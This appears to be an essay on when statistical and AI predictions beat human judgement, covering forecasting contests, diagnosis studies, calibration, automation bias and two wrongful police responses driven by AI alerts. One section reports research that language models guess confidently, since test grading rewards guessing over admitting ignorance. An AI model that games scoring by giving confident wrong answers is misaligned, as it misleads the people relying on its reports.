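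Even when the conditions hold, the argument shows only that the ideal prediction is a group rate, which an expert could in principle report too. The argument also does not cover the studies in which experts had extra information, since they could have used it to divide the group more finely than the formula did. The experts usually failed to benefit from this information, but that is a finding about people and does not follow from the mathematics.

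Good prediction does not always require understanding. In *Epistemology and the Psychology of Human Judgment*, Bishop and Trout give the example of a formula that predicts the auction prices of mature Bordeaux wines from their age and the weather before the harvest. It accounted for 83% of the variation in prices and did better than expert tasters.

Such a formula still depends on human understanding. Burgess relied on expert opinion about which facts were favourable. Grove and Meehl cite evidence that formulas work well even when every factor is given equal weight, which suggests that much of the skill lies in choosing the factors. People also have to notice when a decision will change the pattern a prediction relies on, as it would have for pneumonia patients with asthma.

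Grove and Meehl are too relaxed about using a formula in a new place. They argue that a formula with a 20% advantage over clinicians could lose half of it in another clinic and still do better than the clinicians. That is true if the loss is moderate, but the first Epic sepsis model did no better than guessing in one outside test. They give better practical advice when they suggest that somebody at the new clinic record the formula's hits and misses over a few hundred cases. The same record would show how good the clinicians are, which most clinics don't know.

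### The broken leg

Meehl's best-known example is about an exception, where understanding does improve a prediction. According to a table, Professor Glotz goes to the cinema on 90% of Fridays. This Friday he has a broken leg, so anyone who knows about it will put the probability near zero. They can do this without a record of past broken legs because they know what a broken leg does to a person.

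Meehl accepted that experts can notice exceptions that the statistical methods of his day could not. But he wanted someone to count how often experts are right when they overrule the formula, because people see exceptions where there are none.

Suppose a formula is right in 800 of 1,000 yes-or-no cases, and an expert overrules it in 60. Ten of these are broken legs, where the formula is wrong, so the expert gains ten correct answers. In the other 50, the expert has no good reason to overrule the formula, which is right in 40 and wrong in ten, so the expert loses a net 30. The expert ends up with 780 correct answers, fewer than the formula alone, despite spotting every broken leg. If the expert overruled the formula without good reason in only ten cases, and it was right in eight of them, the total would be 804.

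Whether experts should be free to overrule a score therefore depends on how well their past overrides have turned out. Limiting them to a few clear and serious exceptions will usually work better than letting them overrule the score whenever they have a hunch.

Some clinicians object that averages don't apply to a unique person. Grove and Meehl reply with the example of a prisoner who must play Russian roulette and can choose between a revolver with one bullet in its six chambers and a revolver with five. He would be foolish to ignore the odds just because he will play only once. Recht objects more persuasively that doctors and judges often consider benefits that the score leaves out. For example, the odds are the best guide to whether a defendant will miss a court date, but they don't include what happens to his children if he is in jail.

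Language models complicate Meehl's division of labour. A formula with a fixed list of inputs can't take in a fact like "broke his leg on Tuesday", but if someone writes that fact down where a language model can read it, the model will usually draw the right conclusion.

### Forecasting world events

Forecasting the news is the nearest thing to a broken-leg test for language models, because each question is different and recent events often matter more than old statistics. On 5 September 2026, AI systems took first, second and fifth place in the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal forecasting contest with hundreds of entrants, according to the Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. No AI system had won it before. One question was whether an American state or EU country would restrict the building of data centres.

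Metaculus, which runs the contest, also compares a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best bots. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, gives the bots' average score per question relative to the professionals:

| Season | Bots' score relative to professionals |
|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 |
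| April–June 2025 | −20.03 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The summer result is a statistical tie. If the two teams were equally good, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 94% of the time. The result depends heavily on which bots are on the team, since a team of all 274 bots trailed the professionals by 12.08 points. On the individual leaderboard, professionals took the top four places and six of the top ten.

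In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported a similar result on a different benchmark. Superforecasters are people with outstanding records in earlier forecasting contests. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* disputes the conclusion, arguing that an AI system tied to prediction-market prices will follow the market even when the market overreacts to the news. Good Judgment sells human forecasts, so it has an interest in the answer. Its objection is still reasonable, because a system can score well by copying a good market price without working anything out.

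Copying probably doesn't explain everything the best systems do. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (Telling the Future, 2026), by a forecaster who works with the start-up Preseen, describes how Preseen's system read Amharic documents from Ethiopia's election board for one Metaculus question and followed Vatican newsletters for another about the Pope's travel. The article attributes these systems' strength mostly to how much reading and analysis they can do. They can look up a historical rate for almost every part of a question, where a person short of time would have to guess.

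### Is forecasting "mere correlation"?

If "pattern-matching" means using a stored record of which features go with which outcomes, it does not describe AI forecasting systems well. The Burgess score was based on records of 3,000 parolees, but there is no table of past cases for a question about next month's election in one country. A system has to decide which past events are similar enough to count, find out how often they led to the outcome, and adjust for whatever is different this time.

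The historical rates are still correlations, and human forecasters use them too. Metaculus describes a question from early 2025 on whether Elon Musk would attend the Super Bowl. The professionals gave it 78%, partly because he had gone in the two previous years and was associated with Donald Trump. The bots gave it 20%, and one bot's reasoning cited the lack of any public report that he planned to go. He did not attend. One question is weak evidence, but in this case the professionals had a plausible explanation of why Musk would go, and the bots were more accurate while giving more weight to the lack of an announcement.

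Asking how one event would affect another is a better test of whether a forecaster knows more than correlations. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, from November 2026, distinguishes ordinary forecasts from conditional ones, such as how a Democratic election victory would affect the chance of a stock market crash. About a year earlier, the Forecasting Research Institute had found that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions. The institute's experts thought the systems had probably improved since but were still behind the top superforecasters, and they were preparing a new test.

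A correct conditional forecast can still mislead about causes. Suppose a weakening economy makes voters turn to the Democrats and also makes a crash more likely. Crashes will then be more common after Democratic victories even if the victories don't cause them. A trader can use that forecast as it stands, but a voter deciding whom to support cannot. The evidence for AI forecasting is therefore much stronger on questions about what will happen than on questions about what to do.

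### AI and doctors in diagnosis

In 2025, Takita and colleagues pooled 83 studies of generative AI in diagnosis and found an average accuracy of 52.1%. *AI Performs Good Enough — Until You Need It to Be Right* (Grawitch, 2026) summarises the comparison as showing that the AI systems did considerably worse than expert physicians and about as well as non-experts, meaning doctors still in training. The average combines many models, some much better than others, all now at least two years old.

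A stronger system did far better in a Microsoft study by Harsha Nori and colleagues, *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (2025). They turned 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* into exercises. Each began with a short description of the patient, and the AI system or doctor got further findings and test results only by asking for them before giving a diagnosis. An AI system built on OpenAI's o3 model got 85.5% of the cases right. Experienced doctors who worked through some of the same cases averaged 20%.

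The doctors had to work without colleagues, reference books or AI, which is not how they would normally handle a baffling case. The journal also publishes cases because they are unusual, so neither figure shows how often an ordinary patient would get the right diagnosis. But the study goes beyond Meehl's contests in one respect, because his formulas received a finished list of facts, whereas this system had to work out which facts it needed. It got them from a simulation that answered in text, so the study did not test whether the system would notice something about a real patient that nobody had described.

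These results make it hard to argue that AI systems cannot diagnose well because they do not understand medicine. Even if they lack some kind of understanding, they solved cases that most doctors could not solve alone.

### Outcomes that nobody predicts well

Other predictions are poor however sophisticated the model is. In the Fragile Families Challenge, which Matthew Salganik and colleagues reported in 2020, 160 teams tried to predict six outcomes at age 15 for children from more than 4,000 American families, including their school grades and whether their family had been evicted. The teams had thousands of survey answers about each family, from the child's birth to age nine.

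The organisers scored predictions on children whose outcomes they had kept secret, using

R² = 1 − (total squared error of the model) / (total squared error of predicting the average for everyone)

An R² of 1 means perfect prediction, and 0 means no better than predicting the average. The best models reached about 0.2 for school grades and material hardship, and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes. They were only slightly better than a simple model that used four inputs chosen by experts.

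If complex methods had been finding patterns that simple ones miss, the gap between them should have been larger. More likely, the survey answers contained little of what determined the outcomes. A family's eviction may depend on a parent losing a job five years after the last interview. Neither a person nor a machine could learn that from the earlier answers, however much they understood.

The challenge does not prove that these outcomes are unpredictable in principle, since richer data or many more families might help. A social worker who knows a family well might know something the survey did not cover, though the challenge did not test whether social workers would predict any better. Still, anyone who sells a tool for predicting people's lives should have to show that it predicts better than a model with four well-chosen inputs.

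### Seven objections to predicting people's futures

Low accuracy is one of seven objections that Angelina Wang, Sayash Kapoor, Solon Barocas and Arvind Narayanan raise in *Against Predictive Optimization* (2024). "Predictive optimization" is their term for the common practice of using machine learning to predict what will happen to individual people, then making decisions about them based on those predictions. For example, courts use risk scores to decide who stays in jail before trial, and employers use scores to choose whom to hire. They argue that the same flaws recur across such uses, so developers should have to show that a particular tool avoids them.

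The table below sorts the objections by whether they depend on a lack of understanding. The examples and the last column are not from the paper.

| Objection | Example | Does it depend on a lack of understanding? |
|---|---|---|
| A good prediction may not lead to a good decision | A court predicts missed hearings but does not learn that a text reminder would prevent them | Partly: knowledge of causes would help |
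| The tool predicts a poor substitute for what people care about | Records show arrests, not crimes | No |
| The training data differ from the cases in use | A tool from one city goes to another | Partly: a model of the causes may carry over better |
| Some social outcomes are hard to predict | Evictions in the Fragile Families Challenge | No |
| The tool works worse for some groups, and technical fixes do not cure this | The records for one group contain more errors | Mostly no |
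| People cannot effectively contest a decision | A defendant cannot find out why the score was high | No |
| People change their behaviour to get a better score | Applicants add keywords to their CVs | Partly: keywords do not make anyone better at the job |

A tool that understood people perfectly would still predict arrests if its developers told it to, and a court could still refuse to explain the tool's scores. But knowledge of causes would help with three of the objections. A hiring tool that measured an applicant's skills would be harder to cheat than one that counted keywords, because the easiest way to raise the score would be to acquire the skills.

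The strongest objections to predictive optimization therefore support caution about a particular use of prediction, not the claim that AI systems fail because they only match patterns. These objections would also apply to Burgess's hand-counted score. Recht quotes the paper's remark that treating pretrial risk as a prediction problem does not improve "our understanding of the underlying phenomenon", and the people who lack that understanding are those who run the courts.

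### Predicting who will do badly and knowing what would help

Suppose an employment office has 100 places on a training course and two groups of jobseekers. These invented figures show the share of each group who will still be out of work in a year:

| Group | Without the course | With the course | People helped by 100 places |
|---|---|---|---|
| High risk | 90% | 88% | 2 |
| Medium risk | 50% | 30% | 20 |

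A model that predicts unemployment accurately will rank the high-risk group first. If the office follows the ranking, the course will get two people into work instead of 20. A more accurate model of the same kind would not fix this, because the office needs the difference between the two percentages, and the model estimates only the first.

Grove and Meehl considered the objection that clinicians want to change behaviour, not just predict it. They answered that anyone who chooses a treatment is predicting that it will help. They are right, but choosing a treatment requires a prediction for each option, and the surest way for the office to get those predictions is to assign places on the course at random.

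The office may also have a good reason to help the high-risk group first, because its members are worse off. It would then be choosing to help fewer people in greater need. It should make that choice knowingly, and it should probably look for something that helps this group more than the course does.

*Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025) reports mixed results from real programmes. At Georgia State University, a six-year randomised trial of a data-driven advising programme raised the graduation rate by seven percentage points. The trial tested advising and data together, so it does not show how much the predictions contributed. Students may have benefited mainly from having an adviser contact them. A study of Wisconsin's system for predicting which pupils would drop out of school found weak effects or none.

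Estimating the right quantity is also not enough if nobody acts on the estimate. Liu and colleagues describe a large pilot in which employment caseworkers largely ignored recommendations based on which programme would help each jobseeker most.

### Better predictions or more places

An organisation can spend money on improving its predictions or on offering help to more people. Fischer-Abaigar, Kern and Perdomo (2025), in *The Value of Prediction in Identifying the Worst-Off*, compared these options using records of 274,515 German jobseekers. They trained a model to predict how long a person would stay unemployed, using records of people who became unemployed in 2010 and 2011, and tested it on people who became unemployed in 2015. Its R² was 0.15, which is typical for predictions of this kind.

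Even this weak model was useful. About 150 in every 1,000 periods of unemployment lasted more than a year. An office that could interview only 100 of the 1,000 jobseekers would find about 15 of those 150 by picking people at random, and about 42 by using the model. With 250 interviews it would find about 84, and it would need roughly 400 to find three-quarters of the 150.

To compare the two ways of spending money, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues use a ratio:

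prediction-access ratio = (extra people found by expanding capacity) / (extra people found by improving prediction)

If the ratio is 3, expanding capacity is the better choice as long as it costs less than three times as much as improving the model. For increases of 10 percentage points in capacity and 0.1 in R², the ratio was above 1 over a wide range of capacities. The paper's mathematical analysis explains why. Better prediction matters most at two extremes, and most public programmes fall between them. At one extreme, the model is close to useless, so almost any information beats picking at random. At the other, the model is close to perfect, capacity matches need and only the last few errors remain.

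A decision tree small enough to fit on one sheet of paper did nearly as well as the full model, finding between 1% and 8% fewer of the people at risk, depending on capacity. Caseworkers could read and question the tree, and an office could make up the difference with some extra interviews.

The study assumes that an unnecessary interview does no harm, which is reasonable for an offer of job counselling but not for a child-protection investigation. It also counts the people an office finds without measuring whether the counselling helps them. If it doesn't, neither doing more interviews nor improving the model will get anyone a job.

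Waiting for better data also has a drawback. In *The Hidden Cost of Waiting for Accurate Predictions*, Shirali, Procaccia and Abebe (2025) analyse a mathematical model in which an organisation learns more about each person every month, but the people at highest risk are also the first to lose their home or drop out of school. Suppose 20 tenants each have a 50% chance of eviction every month. After two months, the housing office will know much more about the remaining tenants, but about 15 of the 20 will already have lost their homes. The remaining tenants are also more alike, which makes them harder to rank. The paper shows that the ranking can get worse overall even as each individual prediction improves, especially when risks are very unequal. In that situation, a housing office does better to act early on a rough ranking.

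## Whether errors can be foreseen and caught

A housing office can act on a rough ranking if it knows how rough the ranking is. A doctor who knew which of a system's answers were doubtful could check those and rely on the rest. This depends on how well the system's stated confidence tracks its errors, and on whether the people who read its output catch the errors that remain.

### Calibration

A system is well calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right. When a calibrated weather forecaster gives a 70% chance of rain, it rains about 70% of the time. The table shows an invented system that gives 1,000 answers on familiar cases and then 1,000 on cases from a new setting.

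| Stated confidence | Answers | Right, familiar cases | Right, new cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 500 | 475 (95%) | 400 (80%) |
| 80% | 300 | 240 (80%) | 195 (65%) |
| 60% | 200 | 120 (60%) | 110 (55%) |

A common summary, the expected calibration error, takes the gap between confidence and accuracy in each row and weights it by the row's share of the answers. It is 0 for the familiar cases. For the new ones it is

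0.5 × 0.15 + 0.3 × 0.15 + 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.13

Someone who acted on all 500 of the most confident answers would expect 25 mistakes. On the new cases they would get 100.

Calibration can fail even when a model relies on the right evidence. In the earlier scanner example, the shadow on the lung appears in 80% of sick patients and 20% of healthy ones. If half the patients are sick, a patient with the shadow has an 80% chance of disease. At a hospital where only 10% are sick, every 100 patients would include about 8 sick and 18 healthy people with the shadow, so the chance is about 31%. The shadow is as good a sign as before, but a model that still reports 80% is badly overconfident. Developers can correct for this if they know the new rate of disease, but they can't tell from the score alone that the rate has changed.

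Confidence scores can also be well calibrated without helping anyone decide which answers to check. A system that reported 83.5% confidence for every familiar case in the table would be perfectly calibrated, since that is how often it is right overall, but its confidence would be the same for right and wrong answers.

### Why language models guess

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked a language model for the birthday of Adam Kalai, the first author, and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave a different wrong date in each of three attempts.

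"Why Language Models Hallucinate" traces plausible but false statements partly to pretraining. Nobody can infer a stranger's birthday from general patterns, so a model can only learn it from its training text. According to the paper, if 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear only once, a base model can be expected to get at least 20% of birthday facts wrong. Deeper understanding would not help, but the model could still say that it does not know.

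Kalai and colleagues argue that models often guess instead of saying "I don't know" because of how developers grade them. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". Suppose a model knows the answers to 70 of 100 questions and has a 20% chance of guessing each of the others correctly. Guessing would raise its score from 70 to about 76, but it would also add about 24 wrong answers. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular tests and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know" and the tenth gave partial credit at most.

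Their remedy is to tell the model to answer only if its confidence is above a threshold t, and to deduct t/(1 − t) points for each wrong answer. If the model has a probability p of being right, its expected score for answering is

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

which is above zero only when p is greater than t. With a threshold of 75%, a wrong answer costs three points. The guesser in the example would then score 76 − 72 = 4, and the model that admits ignorance would still score 70.

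This explains why a model might guess when it has some internal sign of doubt, but it does not explain every confident error. A model may give a high probability to a popular misconception it learned from its training data, and it would still give that answer if the grading changed. Training can also damage a model's existing calibration. Kalai and colleagues reproduce a chart in which GPT-4's probabilities on multiple-choice questions were well calibrated after pretraining but less so after reinforcement learning.

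### How well models know when they are wrong

The simplest way to find out how confident a model is in an answer is to ask it. *Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* (2026) argues that the reply is only more text, because training teaches a model what confident people sound like but not how reliable they are. This is a reason to test a model's stated confidence before relying on it, and the results of such tests differ greatly between models.

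In *ConfidenceBench* (2026), ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues put 200 multiple-choice questions to 15 models and asked for a probability with each answer. They deliberately included some questions that only someone who had been there could answer, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a particular day. They used the Brier score, the squared error described earlier, where lower is better. Someone who guesses among four options and always reports 25% confidence would score 0.1875.

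Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro both had Brier scores of 0.103 (lower is better), about the same as a human volunteer (0.105), who had internet access and one minute per question. Five of the 15 models did worse than the honest guesser, and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite scored 0.367. Opus 4.6 was right more often when it reported higher confidence, so its stated confidence helped predict whether it was right. But the Brier score also rewards knowing more answers, and Opus 4.6 was somewhat underconfident on every type of question.

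A model can be well calibrated on one task and not on another. Sánchez (2026), in *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, first gave models simple questions about charts. GPT-5.6 Sol reported an average confidence of 97.9% and was right 97.1% of the time. Sánchez then gave it harder questions that required linking facts across a set of financial documents. Its confidence stayed at about 98%, but its accuracy fell to about 82%. Checking its calibration only on the charts would not have revealed this overconfidence.

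Claude Fable 5 was close to calibrated on the document questions when it had only the relevant files, and mildly overconfident when irrelevant files were mixed in. The test had only 41 document questions, and Sánchez found that several of the study's conclusions depended on how the automatic grader marked answers, so small differences between models mean little.

### Answering only when confident

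If a system's confidence carries information, its developers can have it abstain, which means that it answers only above a confidence threshold and otherwise declines or passes the case to a person. This trades coverage, the share of cases it answers, for accuracy. For the invented system in the first table, the trade looks like this:

| Answers only above | Coverage | Accuracy, familiar cases | Accuracy, new cases |
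|---|---|---|---|
| No threshold | 100% | 83.5% | 70.5% |
| 70% confidence | 80% | 89.4% | 74.4% |
| 90% confidence | 50% | 95% | 80% |

The threshold still helps on the new cases because more confident answers are still right more often. But a hospital that chose the 90% threshold to get 95% accuracy would have four times as many errors as it planned for among the answers that met the threshold. Where to set the threshold also depends on how much harm errors cause and how much work human review takes.

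Confidence is a much better guide to errors in some models than in others. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) found that no model was well calibrated overall on proof tasks. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 each had an average calibration error of 0.12, but at the highest confidence level GPT-5.2's error fell to 0.008 while Gemini's stayed at 0.12. A user could therefore rely more on GPT-5.2's most confident answers to these tasks than on Gemini's.

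The newest models have improved on a test that penalises wrong guesses. *AA-Omniscience* (2025) consists of difficult factual questions. Its score is roughly the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, with no penalty for declining to answer. In November 2025, Artificial Analysis (2025), the firm that runs the test, reported that the best models scored only slightly above 0. Artificial Analysis' *All evaluations* now lists Gemini 4 Carbon as the leader, with 54.

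Claude Fable 5.1 gets the most answers right, 68%, but scores only 46. This implies that it answers about 22% of the questions wrongly and declines about 10%, so it gives a wrong answer about twice as often as it declines. Gemini 4 Carbon leads the table with fewer right answers, so it must also give fewer wrong ones, at most 14%.

How a model reached an answer can also show that the answer is more likely to be wrong. In Sánchez's harder condition, a model that used up its budget had to stop searching and answer. This happened to GPT-5.6 Sol on 20% of questions, and it got 44% of those right, compared with 88% of the rest. A bank that sent these cut-off answers to an analyst would catch many errors without relying on the model's stated confidence.

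### Why people accept wrong answers

Passing doubtful cases to a person helps only if the person can find the mistakes. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) distinguishes errors of commission, in which people follow wrong advice, from errors of omission, in which they miss a problem because the machine did not flag it.

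Fluent text probably makes errors harder to catch. A person usually needs some knowledge to write a clear, detailed explanation with references, so readers reasonably treat those qualities as signs of competence. But a language model can write just as well when its answer is wrong, so the reader is relying on a shortcut, much as the X-ray networks did. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites a study by Umerenkov and colleagues in which a language model's explanations made physicians more likely to agree with a diagnosis, even though the explanations contained significant errors.

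Expertise only partly protects people from wrong AI advice. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The suggestions were deliberately wrong in 12 of 40 cases. When they were wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. The paper also cites an experiment in which Gaube and colleagues gave people human-written advice, some of it labelled as AI advice. Wrong advice made their decisions worse whichever label it carried, so part of the problem is that people struggle with bad advice in general.

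Cited sources can mislead too. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), Chanda, Wies and colleagues had 46 physicians answer multiple-choice questions about skin conditions. They first answered alone. They then saw an AI system's answer with its sources, judged whether the sources supported that answer, and could then revise their own answer. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%.

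When physicians started with the right answer and the AI had the wrong one, they kept their own answer in 23 of 25 cases if they thought no source supported the AI, but in only eight of 23 if they thought one did. References are evidently a poor safeguard when they seem to support a wrong answer, although these numbers are small. The physicians' judgements about the sources were also not assigned at random, so harder questions may explain part of the difference.

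*Trusting the Tool* also reports that people overrely on AI less often when they must decide before seeing its advice. Chanda's physicians decided first, and many still abandoned correct answers after seeing the advice.

### When people and AI do better together

The harm that wrong advice does in practice depends on how often the system gives it. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a randomised trial in which pathologists made diagnoses with and without AI help. The AI was wrong in only 120 of 5,264 observations, and in 12 of those, pathologists adopted its mistake and became less accurate. Overall, the help improved diagnoses more often than it worsened them.

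In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in tissue samples. In 560 assessments with AI support, they moved across an important 25% cut-off to agree with the AI 67 times. These changes corrected 29 errors but replaced 38 correct judgements with wrong ones. Time pressure did not make experts more likely to abandon a correct judgement, but it made the resulting errors larger.

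People using AI often do better than people alone, but no better than the AI alone. *AI Consilium* summarises three randomised trials, published from 2024 to 2026, in which doctors used AI to diagnose or manage cases. AI clearly improved doctors' results in two of the trials, but doctors using AI did not reliably outperform the AI alone in any of the three.

The counts in the study by Chanda and colleagues show what was lost:

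| Who decides | Right, out of 736 decisions |
|---|---|
| Physicians alone | 521 (70.8%) |
| Physicians with AI | 608 (82.6%) |
| AI alone | 644 (87.5%) |
| Physician or AI right | 692 (94.0%) |

The last row shows what a physician could have achieved by always knowing whether to trust their own answer or the AI's. Because the physicians and the AI made different mistakes, combining their answers could have worked better than relying on either alone, but the physicians often chose the wrong answer. Following the AI every time would have worked better on these questions. It might not work better with real patients, because a doctor can examine them and the AI can't.

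Some combinations of human and AI outperform either alone. In Brewster and colleagues' study of discharge instructions, raters preferred GPT-4o drafts corrected by professional translators over translations by either alone. The translators could compare every sentence with the original. Physicians checking a translation into a language they can't read have much less to check against, as do doctors choosing between two plausible diagnoses. *Trusting the Tool* cites similar evidence that explanations reduce over-reliance when checking the AI's answer is easy compared with doing the task alone.

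### The Baltimore alert

On 20 October 2025, student Taki Allen finished a bag of Doritos outside Kenwood High School in Baltimore County and put the empty bag in his pocket. The Baltimore Banner reported that minutes later, police officers pointed guns at him, handcuffed him and searched him, and found only the bag.

The school system uses Omnilert, software that searches camera images for guns. An alert from Omnilert means that an image shows something that might be a gun, and trained safety staff are supposed to decide whether to call the police. Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025) gives the sequence:

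- At 7:04 p.m., Omnilert sent an alert.
- By 7:06, two school safety officials and a police officer who works with schools had reviewed it and cancelled it.
- At 7:17, the principal reported the alert to the school's police officer, who called the local precinct because it was after hours.
- At 7:23, police arrived in response to a report of a suspicious person with a weapon.

The people responsible for checking the alert caught the error within two minutes. According to The Baltimore Banner's account of the state inspector general's report, the principal opened the alert on a phone and enlarged the image, which can cause a user to miss the cancellation message. The principal noticed the cancellation only after the police had cleared the school grounds. Fifteen people had received the alert, most of them only for information. Investigators could not confirm that administrators had attended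 the training they were supposed to.

The software had sent thousands of alerts since 2023, and fewer than 1% had required a call to the police. The alert was therefore weak evidence of a gun even before anyone looked at the image, and weaker still after the safety staff had checked it. But the officers on their way to the school received a message that described a person with a weapon and left out both the doubt and the cancellation.

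### The arrest of Angela Lipps

In April and May 2025, a woman used fake IDs to take money from banks in and around Fargo, North Dakota. Police in neighbouring West Fargo searched for the face on one of the IDs with Clearview AI, which compares a photo with billions of others collected from the internet. The search returned Angela Lipps, a 50-year-old grandmother in Tennessee, as a potential suspect, and West Fargo police passed the result to Fargo police. Sottile reports in *Police used AI facial recognition to arrest a Tennessee woman* that a judge signed a warrant on 1 July and police arrested Lipps on 14 July. She stayed in jail until 24 December, the day after the authorities dropped the charges. Her lawyer had found bank records showing she was in Tennessee at the time of the crimes.

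The match could identify the thief only if the photo on the ID showed Lipps and the woman using the ID was the woman in its photo. Even flawless facial recognition could confirm only the first condition. Fargo's police chief admitted that his detectives wrongly assumed West Fargo had also searched for the face in the banks' surveillance images, according to MPR News' *Fargo police chief apologizes for mistakes in AI-aided arrest* (2026). WDAY Radio's *Fargo Police chief announces changes to policy, procedure regarding artificial intelligence* quotes him describing the result as "not an identification, it's a potential suspect".

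A detective checked the match by comparing the surveillance video with Lipps's social media and driving licence photos, according to Reason's *Fargo Police Refuse To Apologize To Tennessee Grandma* (2026). But this check was not independent of the software's match. The software had picked Lipps because her face resembled the one on the ID, so a person comparing faces was likely to see a resemblance too. If one woman in 100,000 looks enough like the thief to pass such a comparison, then 1,000 women in a population of 100 million women would pass, and resemblance alone would give each about a 1 in 1,000 chance of being the thief.

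A numerical score would not necessarily have made the doubt clearer. Facial recognition systems often report a similarity score, which measures how alike two faces look, not the probability that they belong to the same person. In a lawsuit over an arrest in Nevada, a former casino guard said he had received up to a dozen false alerts a day with similarity scores of 100%, according to Biometric Update's *Reno PD liability in facial recognition arrest lawsuit comes down to training*.

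Some facts are still in dispute. Lipps is suing for $10 million and says she looks nothing like the woman in the video. Biometric Update's *Police deny legal wrongdoing in arrest prompted by false facial recognition match* reports that the city denies relying on the match alone but acknowledges that its police had no written policy or in-house training on facial recognition. The city has asked the judge to dismiss the case, according to Electric 94.9's *Fargo Police ask judge to dismiss Elizabethton resident’s $10 million suit* (2026). The match may not explain all her time in jail, because Gulf News' *Woman jailed for nearly 6 months after facial-recognition lead seeks $10 million* reports that part of her detention in Tennessee also involved unrelated probation violations.

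### The machine or the procedure

University of Virginia researchers Maria Lungu and Steven Johnson, writing about these two cases in Salon, say that AI systems produce probabilities and people treat them as certainties. This fits the Lipps case well, but in Baltimore the safety staff treated the alert as uncertain, and the doubt disappeared only as other people passed the message on.

Better recognition might have prevented the Baltimore alert. People who looked at the same image quickly decided that it did not justify a police response, so they evidently saw or understood something the software missed. But software that monitors thousands of cameras will produce some false alarms at any threshold low enough to catch most guns. The school system had planned for that by having people review each alert, and Allen would have been left alone if the principal had seen the result of the review.

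Lack of understanding explains even less about the arrest of Lipps. If a person with an excellent memory for faces had seen the fake ID and named her, that person would have understood what a face and bank fraud are, but the police would still have needed evidence that Lipps had been in Fargo. The West Fargo police had the same match as the department that sought her arrest, and they concluded that they did not have enough evidence to charge anyone in their own case.

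The technology also contributed by comparing the ID with billions of photos and picking out a stranger more than 1,000 miles away, which no witness could have done. A search that large makes police much more likely to find an innocent person who looks right, so a resemblance found this way should count for less than one noticed by a witness who already knew the suspect.

Fargo police commanders must now approve and track facial recognition searches, and only state or federal agencies may run them, according to Prairie Public's *Fargo PD's use of facial recognition technology is now under review* (2026). The new rules should prevent another mix-up over which photos were searched. But searches will still sometimes return a lookalike, and comparing the faces again may not expose the mistake. Evidence of where the suspect was on the day of the crime, like the bank records that freed Lipps, is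 a much better test.

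## How far to restrict reliance on AI judgements

A request for Angela Lipps's bank records would have cost the Fargo police very little compared with the five months she spent in jail. Whether a check is worth making depends on how often the machine is wrong, how much harm an error does, how likely the check is to catch it and what the check costs. Suppose a system gets a share e of cases wrong, each error costs L, a reviewer catches a share d of the errors, and reviewing one case costs c. Review then pays when

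d × e × L > c

If the error rate (e) is 2%, the loss per error (L) is $10,000 and the cost of reviewing a case (c) is $20, errors cost an average of $200 per case. A reviewer who catches half of them saves an average of $100 per case, while one who catches only 10% saves $20, just enough to cover the review.

Even when errors are serious, review is therefore justified only if the reviewer can find them. The share of errors that reviewers catch varies widely, as it did among the physicians judging Chinese translations, and automation bias can lower it further.

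The rule also shows when a better model makes review unnecessary. If a reviewer catches half the errors, review is worthwhile as long as the system errs in more than 0.4% of cases. The real cut-off is probably higher, since reviewers tend to look less carefully when they rarely find errors.

### What the rule leaves out

The error rate is uncertain whenever a system moves to a new place. Suppose a hospital thinks there is an 80% chance that the rate is still 2% and a 20% chance that it is 10%. The expected rate is 3.6%, so even the reviewer who catches only 10% of errors now saves $36 per case. Reviewing also shows the hospital which of the two rates it has, and it can review less if the rate is still 2%.

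Reviewers also spoil correct answers. If they turn a share r of the correct outputs into errors, the rule becomes

[d × e − r × (1 − e)] × L > c

At the original 2% error rate, a reviewer who catches half the errors but spoils 0.5% of the correct outputs reduces the saving from $100 to $51 per case. Spoiling 1% reduces it to $2, which is less than the review costs. When errors are rare, the reviewer sees far more correct outputs than wrong ones, so even a small rate of bad corrections can remove most of the saving.

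An average error rate also doesn't show how errors cluster. A hundred doctors with different habits might make about 20 mistakes in 1,000 cases, rarely fewer than 11 or more than 29. A single model with a 2% chance of a fault that affects every case has the same average, but it will make either no mistakes or 1,000. A hospital might manage to treat 20 injured patients but not 1,000. But a fault that affects every case is easy to find. A reviewer with a 50% chance of noticing it in any one case would almost certainly notice it within ten, unless the fault is hard to see in every case.

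Some harm is also irreversible. A court can't easily undo a deportation, whereas a hospital that finds a mistranslated page the next morning can still phone the patient. One response is to set L very high for irreversible cases. Another is to delay the irreversible step until somebody has checked the output, which is often less work than reviewing every output.

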